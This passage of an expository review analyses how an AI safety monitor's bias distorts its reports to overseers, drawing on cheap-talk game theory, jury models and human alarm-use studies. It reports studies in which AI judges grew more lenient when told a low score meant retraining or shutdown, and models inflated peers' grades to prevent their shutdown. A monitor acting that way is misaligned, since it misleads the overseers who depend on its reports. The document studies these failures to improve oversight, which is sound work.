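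- If it is above, the two sides make a random draw that neither controls. With probability 4/9 the conversation ends there, and the overseer responds with 0.6.
- Otherwise the monitor adds whether the severity is above 0.4, and the overseer responds with 0.3 or 0.7.

The risk of an early end deters the monitor from exaggerating mild cases. For a case at 0.15, its bias favors a response of 0.3, but trying to get that response would risk one of 0.6.

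Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, compare plain, one-message talk with this floor at every level of bias. Plain talk matches the floor when the bias b is 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on (1/(2N²) for N ranges), and does worse in between.

| Bias (b) | Ranges in plain talk | Overseer's loss with plain talk | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
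| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 |
| 0.3 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0700 |
| 0.5 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

More elaborate communication therefore helps little when the bias is small. It helps most around b = 0.25, where direct communication conveys no information but a mediator could still reduce the loss to 0.0625.

The minimum loss also rises fastest when the bias is small. With a yes-or-no decision, the loss grew with the square of the disagreement, so small disagreements caused almost no loss. With richer reports, the loss from a small bias b is about b/3, so halving the bias only halves the loss. Most of this loss comes from missing detail rather than from the bias itself. If the overseer always gave the monitor's ideal response, it would lose just b², or 0.01, but it could do that only by giving the monitor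 authority over the response (perhaps up to a cap), which changes who decides and isn't a form of communication. As long as the overseer is free to choose any response after hearing the report, it can't get its loss below 0.03.

Jain and Roy mainly study cases where the size of the disagreement depends on something both sides could find out. Their example is a regional manager who wants more factory capacity than headquarters does, especially when demand is strong. In one numerical case, if she learns exactly how demand looks, she can credibly make five distinctions about local conditions after bad news and none after good news. With a deliberately vaguer forecast, she can make four or two, and headquarters does better overall. Similarly, if higher stakes make a monitor exaggerate more, an overseer might gain from not telling it exactly how much is at stake.

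### A few fixed responses instead of a dial

The floor assumes that the overseer can choose any response between 0 and 1. In practice, overseers often have only a few options, and this helps. Suppose the overseer can only ignore a case (0), read the log (1/3), pause the agent (2/3) or shut it down (1). With b = 0.1, the monitor does best to recommend the option closest to s + 0.1. It therefore switches to the next stronger option at severities of about 0.07, 0.4 and 0.73, whereas the overseer would rather switch at about 0.17, 0.5 and 0.83.

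The overseer still does best to follow these recommendations. When the monitor recommends a pause, the average severity is 0.57, which is closer to 2/3 than to 1/3. All four reports remain in use, and the overseer's average loss is 0.019. That is about twice what it would lose with the same four options and full information (0.009), but well below the 0.0308 it would lose if it could choose any response.

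This works only if the steps are more than 2b apart and the overseer has no responses in between. If the overseer could respond to a recommended pause with 0.57, it would. The monitor would then start to recommend pauses for milder cases and shutdowns for cases that merit a pause, and the four reports would be reduced to two again. So giving staff a finer range of responses to a strategic monitor can leave them with less information to act on.

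### An overseer with evidence of its own

Overseers may also have evidence that the monitor lacks, such as a user complaint or a record from another security system. The argument that only one distinction can survive then no longer applies. Even if the decision is yes or no, a report can matter by degrees, because it changes how strong the overseer's own evidence must be to justify investigating. By the standard of a monitor with a threshold of 0.4, the overseer should investigate a case at 0.99 almost regardless of other evidence, but a little contrary evidence should be enough to stop it from investigating a case at 0.41.

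Li, Rosen and Suen (2001), in *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees*, study a problem of this kind, using a jury of two as the example. Each juror has a private piece of evidence, and its strength is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if the defendant is innocent. When the two pieces are independent, their ratios multiply and the logarithms of the ratios add up. Each juror wants to convict if the total reaches log k, where

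k = (cost of a false conviction × chance of innocence) / (cost of a false acquittal × chance of guilt).

Suppose the jury convicts if the two reported log-likelihoods add up to at least log K, and one juror's own k is lower than K because it considers false convictions less serious. If the other juror reports honestly, this juror can get the verdicts it wants by adding log(K / k) to its report. When K is 1 and k is 0.1, the juror adds log 10. If its evidence is three times as probable under guilt as under innocence, it reports the evidence as thirty times as probable.

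Dividing a juror's report by ten doesn't correct a known tenfold overstatement, because the juror would respond by overstating a hundredfold. Li and colleagues prove that there is no stable outcome in which both jurors' reports reveal their exact evidence. If there were one, the jury could build the decoding of both reports into its rule, and honest reporting would then be the best policy for both jurors. But when jurors have different standards, no rule can match both of them. A juror whose standard differs from the rule's always gains by shading an honest report, so honest reporting can't be best for both.

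Jurors can still report in coarse categories, and with two categories each they are simply voting. Voting together can push their bars for conviction further apart than their underlying disagreement would. Suppose each juror's evidence has a d′ of 1, a single vote is enough to convict, and the jurors' values of k are 2 and 0.5. Deciding alone, they would set their bars 1.39 apart on the evidence scale. When they vote together, the bars in the model are 2.55 apart. The vote of the juror with the higher bar matters only if the other juror votes to acquit, and it takes very strong evidence to outweigh a vote to acquit from someone so ready to convict.

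Additional categories recover part of the loss. If the jurors can also abstain, and two abstentions lead to conviction, both do better on average than with two options. They abstain when the evidence is middling and vote only when it is stronger. Finer scales are possible, but the cut points must stay a minimum distance apart, and that distance grows with the disagreement. For a monitor, this suggests that adding "unsure" between a flag and silence may be worthwhile, even if a scale from 0 to 100 would soon lead to exaggerated reports.

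Much of the jury model carries over to a monitor and its overseer. They weigh false alarms against misses differently, and each may have evidence the other lacks. The closest match is an automated pipeline that adds the monitor's log-odds to other signals and acts whenever the total passes a fixed cutoff, because the jury's rule is also fixed and neither juror can disregard the other. A person who reads the report and then decides can disregard it, so the report becomes cheap talk again. That person also has no reason to distort their own evidence, which removes half of the manipulation in the jury model. The independence assumption is less likely to hold for a monitor and its overseer. If the overseer's evidence comes from the same log the monitor read, multiplying the two likelihood ratios counts some of it twice.

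Letting the two sides talk freely before they decide doesn't restore full honesty. Li and Suen (2009), in *Decision-making in Committees*, report a result by Coughlan on juries that hold a non-binding straw poll before voting. Jurors can reveal everything they know if their preferences are identical, but not if their preferences are known to differ, whatever the voting rule. Li and Suen also describe examples by Austen-Smith and Feddersen in which uncertainty about each other's preferences makes full revelation possible under majority rule. A monitor's bias could therefore damage communication more when both sides know about it.

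Giving the overseer better evidence also has a drawback. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) summarizes a group of papers on listeners with private information, most of which use versions of Crawford and Sobel's model. They typically find that the listener's own information makes the adviser's reports coarser, and that the effect grows as that information becomes more accurate. A likely reason is that an overseer with its own evidence reacts less strongly to an overstated report, and the risk of an overreaction was what discouraged exaggeration. The overseer may still be better off, because it can use its own evidence. But Jain and Roy cite an earlier proof that better public information can leave the listener worse off overall, because the adviser reveals less.

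### How far the numbers carry

All the losses given for plain talk assume that the two sides settle on the finest ranges available, but they might not. With b = 0.01, there is a stable outcome for every number of ranges from one to seven. With one range, the overseer ignores every report, an outcome that also appeared in the yes-or-no case.

There are reasons to expect something better. Both sides have a lower average loss with more ranges. Sobel's notes also describe a test that, in this model, only the outcome with the most ranges passes. The test requires that, in the mildest possible case, the monitor not prefer that the overseer learn the truth. With b = 0.1, an overseer that ignores reports responds to that case with 0.5, which is 0.4 away from the monitor's ideal of 0.1. An overseer that knew the truth would respond with 0, which is only 0.1 away, so the outcome with no communication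 fails the test. The outcome with two ranges passes because its response of 0.15 is only 0.05 away. Sobel lists several ways to justify the test, such as allowing a small chance that the monitor is always honest or that the overseer believes whatever it reads.

Even so, Jain and Roy concede that the theory does not strictly rule out the case where the overseer ignores the reports. An overseer who has stopped heeding an eager monitor may therefore keep getting worthless reports.

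The exact figures also depend on assuming squared losses and equally common severities, but most of what an agent does is harmless or nearly so. Dilmé analyzes other distributions for the case where the bias is small. If mild cases are more common, the cases within any range cluster at its mild end, so the overseer responds below the middle of the range. That gives an eager monitor even more reason to overstate, so reports on severe cases have to be even vaguer to keep it from overstating. If the mildest cases are 100 times as common as the most severe, with an exponential decline in between, Dilmé's approximation gives a top range about 2.6 times as wide as when all severities are equally common.

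When a monitor's bias varies with severity, reducing it by the same proportion everywhere always improves communication in Dilmé's model, but reducing it in only some cases can make communication worse. In the paper's example, a central bank may communicate less clearly with the public after it replaces its governor with one who is just as tough on high inflation but more relaxed about low inflation. A monitor that overstates mild cases and understates severe ones could have the same problem. If its two biases balance, its reports are vague in the middle of the scale and precise at both ends. If retraining then removes only the bias on mild cases, its reports on those cases become vaguer, because that bias had made reports more precise toward the mild end.

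## Do AI monitors shade their reports strategically?

The losses described in the last two sections occur only if a monitor adapts its reports to how the overseer interprets them. The most direct test of whether real models do this has them play Crawford and Sobel's game.

### Language models in the monitor's seat

*Truthful AI Advisors* tested eight language models as senders. Four reason at length before answering (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3), and the other four are older or smaller models such as GPT-4o. Each prompt gave the model the true state (a number between 0 and 1), its bias b (from 0 to 0.12) and the payoff rule. The model then wrote one short message to a receiver in the overseer's role. Some prompts told the model to maximize its payoff, and others stressed honesty. The study used 39,569 model calls.

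The models added their bias to the true state and reported the sum, though in theory they should have given vague ranges. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the numbers they gave were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling them to maximize their payoff made almost no difference.

The table compares how much information the messages carried with the maximum possible in equilibrium. A value of 0 means the message reveals nothing about the state, and 1 means it shows which twentieth of the scale the state is in. The averages exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

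| Bias (b) | Ranges in the best equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information the models conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

A receiver who has learned how a model reports can undo the exaggeration almost completely. At a bias of 0.12, the models' losses imply that such a receiver's average squared error would typically be about 0.002, compared with 0.035 in the best equilibrium and 0.083 with no message.

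Some of the models were sophisticated enough to play the equilibrium. In another condition, where the prompt explained that the equilibrium consists of ranges and gave their number, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84–99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65–80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20–64%, and the four other models almost never did. The formula for the boundaries is standard, so the models may have remembered it rather than worked it out. As a check, the researchers also gave a number of ranges that was too high by two, which no equilibrium at that bias can have. Gemini ignored the false number and stated the true ranges in 9–35% of messages. GPT-5.5 hardly ever did, and instead used labels such as "Interval 9" that fitted the false number.

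Vagueness didn't benefit the models in this setup, so the test can't show what they would do where it does. For that reason, the researchers warn against concluding that models can be strategic but choose to be honest. The receiver was a statistical procedure, fitted afterwards to each model's messages, that responded to each message with the average state behind it. A sender that reveals everything to such a receiver loses only the square of its bias, which is 0.0144 at a bias of 0.12. A sender that reports only which of the two equilibrium ranges the state falls in also loses from the receiver's error, for a total of about 0.05. Consistent with this, the hint about the number of ranges raised the models' own losses in 29 of 32 cases.

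A strategic sender that expects the receiver to take its numbers at face value should also add exactly b to the truth. To separate the two explanations, an experiment could tell the model that the receiver subtracts 0.12 and check whether the model starts adding 0.24. The study did not vary what the models knew about how the receiver would interpret their numbers.

The study also shows that an overseer's automated correction can fail when a monitor changes the format of its reports. The original analysis took the first number in each message and fitted a single correction to all those numbers. That worked while the messages were bare numbers. Then GPT-5.5 began stating ranges, and four-fifths of its messages at a bias of 0.01 gave the seven equilibrium ranges to six decimals. The analysis still put the information in the messages at only 0.17, and nothing in its output looked wrong. After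 the researchers fixed how the analysis read the messages, the figure rose to 0.54.

### Judges who know what a verdict will cause

A monitor in use may well have information about what happens to an agent it flags, even though it isn't given a measure of its own bias. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether this information changes verdicts. Three open-weight models judged 1,520 AI responses, ranging from clearly safe to openly harmful, as safe or unsafe. Each model judged every response under four sets of instructions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. One set was neutral, and each of the others added a consequence: low-scoring models would have to be retrained, low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

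The effect was largest on borderline responses, such as one that states factually which household chemicals react dangerously but leaves out the safety warnings. The table shows how often each judge called borderline responses unsafe when the prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

| Judge | No stakes | Retraining | Shutdown | Wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
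| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

The largest drop, from 33.1% to 23.3%, means the judge let through nearly a third of the responses it would otherwise have caught. Qwen, at least, raised its threshold for flagging. When the instructions mentioned retraining, it flagged fewer borderline responses but also fewer of the clearly safe ones (7.3%, down from 10%). Its ability to tell the two apart (d′) stayed at about 1.0, while its threshold (c) rose from about 0.8 to 0.95.

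Gupta and colleagues expected the promise of wide release to make judges stricter, since a bad model would then reach more people. Instead, all three judges became more lenient on the borderline HarmBench responses, though two became slightly stricter on the borderline responses from WildGuard, a set of real adversarial prompts. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the leniency comes from a general tendency, learned in training, to avoid conflict when an evaluation seems important, and that the judges aren't reasoning about consequences at all.

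That reading is plausible, but the release condition is weak evidence for it. A judge trying to protect the model would also be lenient there, because a high score gets the model released. Other results are stronger evidence against a plan to protect the model. Permanent shutdown should affect a protective judge most, but on the borderline HarmBench responses it shifted all three judges less than retraining did, and DeepSeek-R1 much less (2.3 percentage points against 7.1). On the borderline WildGuard responses, however, shutdown made two of the three more lenient than retraining did. When the prompts were ordinary questions, all three judges became more likely to mark a refusal to answer as unsafe once they were told the stakes, whereas a judge trying to protect the model would have become less likely to do so.

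The leniency is also less regular than the paper suggests. Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 comparisons on the two safety benchmarks went in the lenient direction, but that figure includes comparisons in which nothing changed. Their detailed results show 46 decreases in the share flagged, 10 ties and 16 increases. Six of the ties involve refusals that Qwen never flagged under any instructions, so it could not become more lenient. Averaged over all types of response, the share flagged fell by 2.7 percentage points on HarmBench and only 0.5 on WildGuard.

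The three stakes conditions are also all compared with the same neutral run. If a judge happened to be strict on that run, it would look lenient in all three comparisons, so the 72 comparisons are much weaker evidence than 72 independent ones would be. No condition added a sentence of similar length that didn't mention stakes. Context changes that involve no stakes can also shift a model's threshold, so some of the leniency may come from the extra text.

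DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before each verdict, and Gupta and colleagues found no mention of the stakes in any of the 4,560 relevant traces. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias. But they only searched for keywords, which can miss paraphrases, and the keywords included everyday words such as "consequence" and "production". It would be surprising if neither word appeared in thousands of discussions of weapons, drugs and chemicals, so the search may not have worked. The finding is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though overseers still shouldn't count on the reasoning to expose a shift like this.

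*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) and a replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* (2026), found that models sometimes inflate another agent's grade when a low grade would get that agent shut down. The replication found about as much inflation when a human employee would lose their job over a low grade.

If this leniency depends only on what the monitor knows about the stakes, the overseer can measure it with the real instructions in place and correct for it like any other fixed bias. It would become the strategic problem that the theory describes if the monitor grew even more lenient once the overseer began to compensate. Gupta and colleagues didn't test that.

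### What trial and error teaches a sender

Simulations can test this, because in a simulation the reader can adapt too. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two simple learning programs play Crawford and Sobel's game against each other. The sender saw one of six states and chose one of six messages, and the receiver chose one of eleven responses. Each program kept a running estimate of how well each choice had worked. It usually made the choice with the highest estimate and occasionally tried another, less and less often over time. Neither program had any representation of the other's goals. They ran the simulation 1,000 times at each of 101 levels of bias, and the programs typically settled into stable behavior in under a million rounds.

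The programs nearly always settled on or near an equilibrium, and their messages became less informative as the bias grew. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next best. Above 0.3, where no informative equilibrium exists, communication broke down. So rewarding a sender for the responses it gets is enough to produce the losses the theory predicts, even if the sender doesn't scheme or understand the game.

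One variation is especially relevant to monitoring, where most cases are mild. When Condorelli and Furlan made the lower states more common, the receiver ended up worse off than if it had ignored the messages, and the sender ended up better off. This shouldn't happen in equilibrium, because a receiver can always ignore the messages. They have no convincing explanation, but suspect it involves ties between equally good responses. The result might also be a quirk of using a small grid.

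In *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026), the sender also learns by trial and error, but the receiver always knows the sender's current code and responds to it optimally. If the two have the same objective, the sender learns to communicate almost perfectly, even if its starting code is meaningless. In simulations with 21 states, it always achieved at least 98% of the possible benefit.

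Calvano and colleagues prove that learning can't settle at any equilibrium if the sender's bias is at least half the distance between neighbouring states. In their simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the most severe states all share a message. Below them, almost every state has its own message at any given moment, but the sender keeps learning to use the message of a slightly more severe state. As a result, the message that used to mean "very mild" falls out of use. The receiver treats any stray use of it as uninformative and responds near the middle of the scale. The sender prefers that response when the state is middling, so it starts using the message for those states, and the cycle begins again.

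Both sides did better on average with this shifting language than in the best equilibrium. The argument that no precise code can last still holds, since none of these codes lasted. The receiver gained because each code was precise while it lasted, and the receiver always knew which code was in use.

Condorelli and Furlan's programs settled into stable behavior and Calvano and colleagues' sender didn't, perhaps partly because the programs eventually stopped experimenting, while the sender always has a small chance of trying something else. How quickly the receiver adapts probably matters more. Calvano and colleagues show that their results hold if the receiver has to learn the code, as long as it learns faster than the sender. They conjecture that a receiver that learns more slowly would get less information, and that communication might collapse entirely.

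This suggests that how often an overseer remeasures the monitor's bias matters as much as how carefully. If developers retrain the monitor every week on the responses it gets, and the overseer checks the monitor's bias once a year, the overseer is the slow receiver. However, these are toy programs that learned over hundreds of thousands of rounds or more, and how far the results carry over to language models is an open question.

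### Monitors that learn from the overseer's response

A monitor whose weights and instructions stay the same can learn how overseers respond to its flags only if its context contains that information. But developers may well decide to train monitors on this feedback, since staff already record which flags they acted on and those records look like ready-made training data. Details that might seem minor would determine what a monitor learns from them.

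Suppose the monitor earns a point whenever a flag leads to an investigation, and nothing otherwise. Flagging can then only increase its score, so the monitor learns to flag everything, which in the yes-or-no model means a threshold of zero. Its flags carry no information, so a sensible overseer ignores them.

Developers would probably notice that and deduct a point for each flag that doesn't lead to anything. If only confirmed harm counts as leading to something, the monitor scores best by flagging only cases that are more likely harmful than not. An overseer who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm wants to see every case with more than a 1% chance of harm, so the training has produced a monitor that is very reluctant to flag. With a d′ of 2 and a base rate of 1%, it would catch only about 10% of harmful actions, and the misses wouldn't show up in the records.

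If it instead means that someone on the overseer's side decided to investigate, the monitor learns to predict that person's decisions. This is useful if the person has good evidence and judges well. But if they tend to open the cases with the most alarming summaries, the monitor learns to write alarming summaries, and if they have grown tired of alarms, it learns not to raise them.

Scores can go wrong more gradually, as each correction trains the monitor to exaggerate more. Suppose training favors responses 0.1 stronger than the overseer's ideal, and the overseer subtracts another 0.1 from the scores after each round. While the scale has room for higher scores, the response is always 0.1 too strong. That is a squared error of 0.01, only a third of the overseer's loss in the best equilibrium. But the scale ends at 1, so after five corrections the monitor gives the top score to every case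 with severity above 0.4. An overseer who mechanically subtracts 0.5 then responds to the most severe case with 0.5, the ideal response to a case of severity 0.5.

A developer can create the same feedback loop without automated training by rewriting the monitor's prompt whenever too few of its flags lead to investigations.

### Not knowing whose side the monitor is on

An overseer may have to act before it knows what kind of monitor it has. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies an extreme case, in which an AI either shares the decision maker's goals completely or wants the exact opposite. The paper's example is a doctor deciding whom to treat, but an overseer deciding which actions to investigate faces the same form of decision. The overseer knows what share of actions are harmful and decides which features of the actions the AI may use. The AI reports how those features relate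 to harm, and the overseer investigates any group in which the report says at least half of the actions are harmful. The overseer gains 1 for investigating a harmful action, loses 1 for investigating a harmless one, and gains nothing for leaving an action alone.

Checking the AI's report against known totals offers limited protection. Suppose 40% of actions are harmful, and some feature perfectly separates the harmful actions from the harmless 60%. A friendly AI reports this, and the overseer gains 0.4 per action. A hostile AI reports that the smaller group is harmless and that two-thirds of the larger group is harmful. This matches the known total, because two-thirds of 60% is 40%. The overseer then investigates the entire larger group, finds no harmful actions, and loses 0.6 per action.

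The overseer can control how many actions the AI is able to influence. Suppose the overseer knows that 20% of actions are harmful and lets the AI use a single feature that picks out 5% of all actions. The overseer can gain at most 0.05 per action, if those are all harmful, and lose at most 0.05, if they are all harmless. Even a hostile AI can't persuade the overseer to investigate the other 95%, because at most 21% of those could be harmful. A feature that picks out 20% of actions raises both the possible gain and the possible loss to 0.2.

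Because gain and loss rise together, an overseer that simply weighs the two by their probabilities should give the AI full scope if it is more likely friendly than hostile, and none if it is more likely hostile. Partial scope makes sense for an overseer that can tolerate only a certain amount of damage. It also makes sense when harmful and harmless actions are closer to balanced, as in the 40% example, because a hostile AI then has more ways to lie. In that example, the overseer should give full scope only if the chance of hostility is below a third. Between a third and a half, it should hedge with a feature that picks out just under 20% of actions.

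The cutoff of one half assumes that a useful investigation and a wasted one are equally important, which few overseers would accept. Suppose that an overseer considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm and that 0.5% of actions are harmful, so that without a monitor it would investigate nothing. If it investigates the 0.5% of actions that the monitor picks out, it could gain 99 for each or lose 1 for each. By the same reasoning, this is worthwhile unless the monitor is more than 99% likely to be hostile. Now suppose that 2% of actions are harmful, so that the overseer would otherwise investigate everything, and that the monitor clears a small group of them. Each correct clearance gains 1 and each false one can lose 99, so the overseer should accept the clearances only if the chance of hostility is below 1%. It can therefore still be worth acting on an alarm from a barely trusted monitor,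 but not on an all-clear.

Few real monitors would be enemies in this sense. An eager monitor shares the overseer's goal of catching harmful actions and differs only in how many false alarms it would accept to do so. Fudenberg and Liang's worst case therefore overstates the danger from ordinary bias. It is more relevant to an overseer who fears that someone has tampered with the monitor or that training has gone badly wrong.

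In the last part of their analysis, Fudenberg and Liang let the decision maker also limit how predictive the features can be. If no more than a third of cases need action, and the decision maker is neither very trusting nor very suspicious, the best features identify a few cases that definitely need action and group the rest together. The AI's evidence can then prove that action is needed, but never that it isn't. For a monitor of AI agents, a suitable feature might be a command that erases the agent's own activity log, because such commands are rare and have few innocent explanations.

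## Do human overseers discount a biased alarm correctly?

The overseers in the models so far interpreted every report as well as possible. Real overseers are mostly people, who are busy and may have just handled many false alarms from the same monitor. They also tend to have some evidence of their own, such as a quick look at what the agent did. Detection theory gives a standard for combining that evidence with a biased alarm, and psychologists have measured how close people come to it.

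### One threshold after a flag, another after silence

Suppose the overseer measures its own evidence as a likelihood ratio, as the jurors did in the earlier model, and without a monitor investigates once this ratio passes some threshold. The overseer should lower that threshold after a flag, because harm is then more likely even before it looks at its own evidence, and raise it when there is no flag, because harm is then less likely. Robinson and Sorkin worked out these two adjustments in their 1985 contingent-criterion model. Bartlett and McCarley write in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017) that this model has become the usual account of how people work with yes-or-no aids.

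If the monitor flags a share H of harmful actions and a share F of harmless ones, the overseer should multiply its usual threshold by

F / H after a flag, and by (1 − F) / (1 − H) after silence.

The eager monitor from the earlier example flags 98% of harmful actions and 50% of harmless ones. Its flag should only halve the evidence the overseer needs, but its silence should increase that evidence 22-fold. For the reluctant monitor, a flag should reduce the evidence needed by a factor of 22, and silence should only double it.

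The table also shows how much the overseer gains from using its own evidence. Errors are weighted as before, and their total is 1 for an overseer who simply follows a monitor with the same threshold as its own. The last column assumes that the overseer glances at every action, recognises harm as well as the monitor does (d′ = 2), and makes mistakes independently of the monitor's. That column's error rates come from the formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*.

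| Monitor | Multiplier after a flag | Multiplier after silence | Errors when following the flags | Errors when adding own evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 0.51 | 22 | 1.6 | 0.74 |
| Overseer's threshold | 0.19 | 5.3 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Reluctant | 0.05 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.74 |

A monitor's bias does much less harm when the overseer has its own evidence. Either biased monitor then leads to about 20% more weighted error than an unbiased one, compared with about 65% more when the overseer only follows flags. Knowing the bias also helps, even though the monitor reports only flags. If the overseer mistook the eager monitor for an unbiased one and used multipliers of 0.19 and 5.3, its total weighted error would be 0.87 instead of 0.74.

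These figures are optimistic if the person and the monitor look at the same material. Sorkin and Woods modelled the two as watching partly correlated sources, and a second look adds less when both tend to make the same mistakes.

### People move their thresholds too little

Bartlett and McCarley asked 113 people whether images made of blue and orange dots contained more blue or more orange. The dominant colour made up about 52% of each image. On some trials, participants first saw the verdict of an automated aid that they knew was right 93% of the time. The aid was unbiased, so the experiments show how well people use a good signal when there is no bias to correct for.

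Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% of the time with the aid. They would have reached 93% by always copying the aid. According to the formulas, an ideal user with the same eyesight would have reached about 95%. Participants shifted their thresholds toward the aid's verdict, but only about half as far as they should have.

Half-sized shifts don't seem to explain the whole shortfall, because by the same formulas they would still have given about 93%. *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) compared several explanations using a task with numerical readings. The best fit was a mixture in which people shift their threshold too little on some trials and defer to the aid on others, which wastes their own evidence on those trials if they defer at random.

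People's decisions fall short of the ideal even with more reliable aids. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's decisions, but people came closer to the ideal with the weaker ones. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) found the same pattern with 127 participants, whose decisions fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

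With the eager monitor, adjusting too little would be a fairly minor mistake. An overseer who moved its threshold half as far as it should after both flags and silence would have a weighted total of 0.78 instead of 0.74. Most of the distortion would come after silence, when the overseer would keep investigating actions even though the lack of a flag was good evidence that they were safe.

### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

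Researchers distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm system. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means not acting when it is silent. An ideal overseer bases compliance only on how often alarms are right, and reliance only on how often silence is right. A monitor that raises many false alarms but misses nothing should therefore get little compliance and complete reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. They had to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The gauge went out of its safe range, which counted as a failure, in 40 of 80 half-minute trials. One group had no aid, another had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were right on 60% of trials. The alarm biased toward sounding went off in all 40 failure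 trials but also in 32 of the 40 normal ones. The alarm biased against sounding gave no false alarms but went off in only eight failure trials. Participants knew in advance which way their alarm was biased.

Under the two-threshold rule, overseers should have treated silence from the eager aid as proof that all was well, and an alarm from the reluctant aid as proof of a failure. An alarm from the eager aid or silence from the reluctant one should have changed their judgment very little (multipliers of 0.8 and 1.25, respectively).

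People whose alarm was biased against sounding came close to this. They acted on every alarm, as quickly as people with a perfect one, and checked the gauge themselves when the alarm was silent. They noticed 95% of the failures it missed, but also reported failures in 18% of the trials when it was correctly silent.

The eager alarm made people worse at detecting failures than having no alarm. Sensitivity (d′) was 2.0 with the eager alarm, 2.6 with the reluctant alarm and 3.0 with no alarm. People with the eager alarm took 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alarm, while people with no alarm responded to the same failures in 0.9 seconds. People with the eager alarm also agreed with 35% of its false alarms, so they were not simply ignoring it. They seem to have checked each alarm slowly and still given it too much weight.

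They also trusted its silence too little. Before anything happened in a trial, they tracked the target worse than people with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept glancing at the gauge. This may have been sensible, because the eager alarm went off in 72 of the 80 trials and looking ahead would have prepared them for the next one. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because people who had prepared should have answered faster. The experiment had only about eight people in each group, which is too few to settle the matter.

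Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, ran a cleaner test in which sixty students searched blurred grids of numbers for the digit 3 after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". In two of the four groups, the green cue was right 90% of the time, so it should have raised people's thresholds ninefold in both. These groups differed only in the accuracy of the red cue, which was right 95% of the time in the first and 75% in the second. The first group used the green cue, but the second did not. Making the green cue less accurate had no clear effect on how people treated the red one.

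Participants in this experiment saw a cue on every trial and learned after every decision whether they had been right. A common explanation for such results, that people notice false alarms more than misses, therefore fits poorly here. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest people may fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm and so stop trusting an all-clear as soon as they have any doubts about the system.

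An eager monitor raises no alarm in half of cases, and it is almost always right about those. That is the most valuable thing it provides, but an overseer loses the benefit if false alarms lead staff to check the silent cases too, because the monitor then saves them little work.

### When leaning toward alarms helps

False alarms do less damage in some settings. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots steer while watching a traffic display for planes that would pass too close. They tested two versions of an alert, each right for 75% of 80 planes. The version with a neutral threshold made ten false alarms and ten misses, while the one with a lower threshold made 16 false alarms and four misses. The lower threshold reduced compliance but improved the pilots' accuracy and steering.

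The alert in that experiment flagged 47% of harmless planes, close to the eager monitor's 50%, whereas Dixon and colleagues' eager alarm sounded in 80% of normal trials. How eager the alarm is may therefore matter. Responding more slowly could also help the pilots, because a plane's course becomes clearer as it approaches. An overseer reading a finished log gets no similar benefit from waiting.

Studies also disagree about whether false alarms or misses reduce people's trust more. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which people seemed more sensitive to misses. Reducing the share of correct alarms from 90% to 70% cut blind compliance (acting on an alarm without checking it) by about a quarter. Reducing the share of correct silences from 98% to 93% cut blind reliance (trusting a silence without checking it) by as much. But the two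 changes are similar in relative terms, because the first triples the share of wrong alarms, from 10% to 30%, and the second more than triples the share of wrong silences, from 2% to 7%.

Schuler also combined data from 22 studies in which people used an imperfect alarm while doing another task. When the share of correct alarms was ten percentage points higher, people acted on about seven percentage points more of them without checking. The corresponding rise for silence was about nine points, not a statistically significant difference. People also checked alarms and silence less as they became more reliable. They switched from mostly checking to mostly trusting at about 70% correct for alarms and 60% for silence, though only three studies had data on checking.

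People therefore discount unreliable alarms, on average in roughly the right direction. But matching the response rate to the alarms' reliability isn't necessarily a good policy. Suppose 70% of alarms are right, acting on a false alarm is as bad as ignoring a true one, and nobody can check which alarms are right. Someone who acts on a random 70% of alarms makes the right choice 58% of the time, while someone who acts on all of them is right 70% of the time. An average can also hide opposite habits. If seven people in a group of ten always respond and three never do, the group's response rate is also 70%.

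### Graded alarms

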